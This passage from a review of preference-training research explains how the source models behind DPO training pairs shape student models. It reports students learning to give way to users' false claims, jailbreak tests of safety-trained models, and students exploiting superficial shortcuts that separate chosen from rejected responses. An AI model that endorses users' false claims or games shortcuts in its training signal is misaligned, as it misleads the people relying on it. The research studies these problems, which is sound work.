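When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so a team that checked the labels for this problem would have found them mostly right.

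The generators seem to be the cause. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the student on pairs from different generators, with both responses in each pair coming from the same family. The table shows seven of these versions.

| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Chosen generator gives way | Rejected generator gives way | Student gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
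| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Olmo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

The effect depends on the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving way, not on how often the chosen generator gives way. Qwen3 14B rarely gives way, but it does so about nine times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the student learned to give way 36.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B gives way far more often than Qwen3 14B but less than twice as often as its own partner, and it had a smaller effect.

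This follows from how DPO works. With fixed pairs, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the chosen generator's probability of writing a response divided by the rejected generator's. Blank and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates as their predictor, and it explained 76% of the variation between students. The student can also exceed the chosen generator's rate, as it did with bold headings. After training on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, it gave way almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B does.

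Reversing the labels on those pairs cut the rate to 0.6%, but it is not a remedy because the student's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%. Accuracy fell partly because the student often failed to give a readable answer within the length limit.

The team ranked the training pairs by how much each appeared to contribute to the behavior, but removing the top 60,000 didn't make the student give way less often either. The rate rose with the amount of data, from 14% after training on 10,000 size-rule pairs to 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. Six other methods of training on preference pairs raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses raised it less, to 21%.

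Judged pairs from a varied pool had a smaller effect than size-rule pairs. Training on only the judged pairs in the Olmo 3 data gave a rate of 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the size-rule pairs. For Tülu 3, whose preference data comes entirely from a judged pool, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in that data with fixed pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

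The judged Olmo 3 pairs still raised the rate of giving way, which fits the warning about pools. In most of the model families tested, larger models gave way more often. Larger models also tend to write better responses, so even a fair judge will favor models that give way more often.

The increase appeared only when the challenge did not name an alternative. When the challenge named a particular wrong option, the SFT model already switched 97.5% of the time, and DPO changed that rate little.

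### Safety training and swapped roles

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the responses had a large effect on safety training. They built several preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety prompts and used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on them. They then tried to jailbreak each trained model with 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the answer fully harmful, averaged over the six models.

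| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the original dataset | Student's own | 57% |
| From a larger model of a similar kind | Student's own | 55% |
| From GPT-4o | Student's own | 54% |
| Best of six models' responses | Worst of the six | 28% |
| Original dataset, with human labels | Original dataset | 26% |
| Best of 11 models' responses | Worst of the 11 | 22% |
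| Best of the student's own | Worst of the student's own | 14% |

In the last row and in both pools, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Pairs written entirely by the student gave the safest result for all six models. Pairing a stronger model's responses with the student's own gave some of the least safe results.

With GPT-4o's responses chosen, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Both results are consistent with a shortcut, but Wang and colleagues could not identify which features the models relied on. They repeated the training on one of the poorly performing datasets, where the rate was 51%, with the obvious differences between chosen and rejected responses removed. The rate was 49% after matching the average length, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53%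 after matching the relevance of the two responses.

The source mattered far less for general abilities. With the same kinds of pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, each student's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than about two points from one kind of pair to another. Four of those benchmarks test knowledge or common sense, which preference training may not change much whatever the data.

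He and colleagues tested the link between source and label more directly. Every pair contained one response from the student and one from another model, so the mix of sources stayed the same. The table shows averages over ArenaHard, WildBench and LiveBench.

| Who writes the chosen response | Average |
|---|---|
| Sometimes the student, sometimes another model | 29.39 |
| Always the student | 23.37 |
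| Always another model | 15.88 |

Fixing the roles cost 6 points in one direction and 13.5 in the other. He and colleagues suggest that when all the responses on one side come from a single model, the student can exploit superficial patterns. (The sets with fixed roles paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, so wide gaps may also have played a part.)

When outside responses were always chosen, the student ended up only slightly below its average of 16.9 before training on these benchmarks, with most of the loss on LiveBench. The paper calls this a catastrophic collapse and attributes it to DPO suppressing the student's own way of writing. The Olmo 2 pairs may have hurt Olmo 2 1B for a similar reason, since the rejected responses came from the finished version of that same model. Pairs with 32B responses chosen over 1B responses improved all four of the other students trained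 on them.

Pan and colleagues used the same arrangement without collapse, but their student kept writing new rejected responses during training. As the student picks up the outside model's habits, those habits start to appear in the rejected responses too and stop predicting the label. In a fixed dataset, the rejected responses don't change, so the habits keep predicting the label.

### Whether more generators help or harm

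Curci and colleagues recommend using more generators, while Wang and colleagues got their safest models by using one. The two findings are compatible if what matters is how well the source of a response predicts its label. The source doesn't predict the label at all when one model writes both responses, predicts it perfectly when one model always writes the preferred response and another the rejected one, and predicts it partly when a judge labels responses from a pool of models. In the safety experiments, the pool of 11 models also did better on average than the pool of six.

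Pairs from a single student are also on-policy, which is a separate advantage. Huang and Goyal's Gemma-only data avoids this confound because neither response came from the student. It beat the judged Gemma and Mistral pairs by 1.8 points for Llama 2 and 4.6 for Llama 3.2, despite a smaller reward gap. However, its chosen responses were probably better, because each was the best of five from the stronger generator.

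A team with two generators and a judge could test the explanation with little extra work by balancing the pairs. If Gemma wins 70% of the comparisons, the team can keep every pair that Mistral won and an equal number that Gemma won. That leaves 60% of the data, and each generator wins half of those pairs. The team could then train one model on the balanced set and another on a random 60% of the judged pairs. Both sets would have the same size and the same judge, so comparing the two models would show how much of the remaining harm comes from the source.
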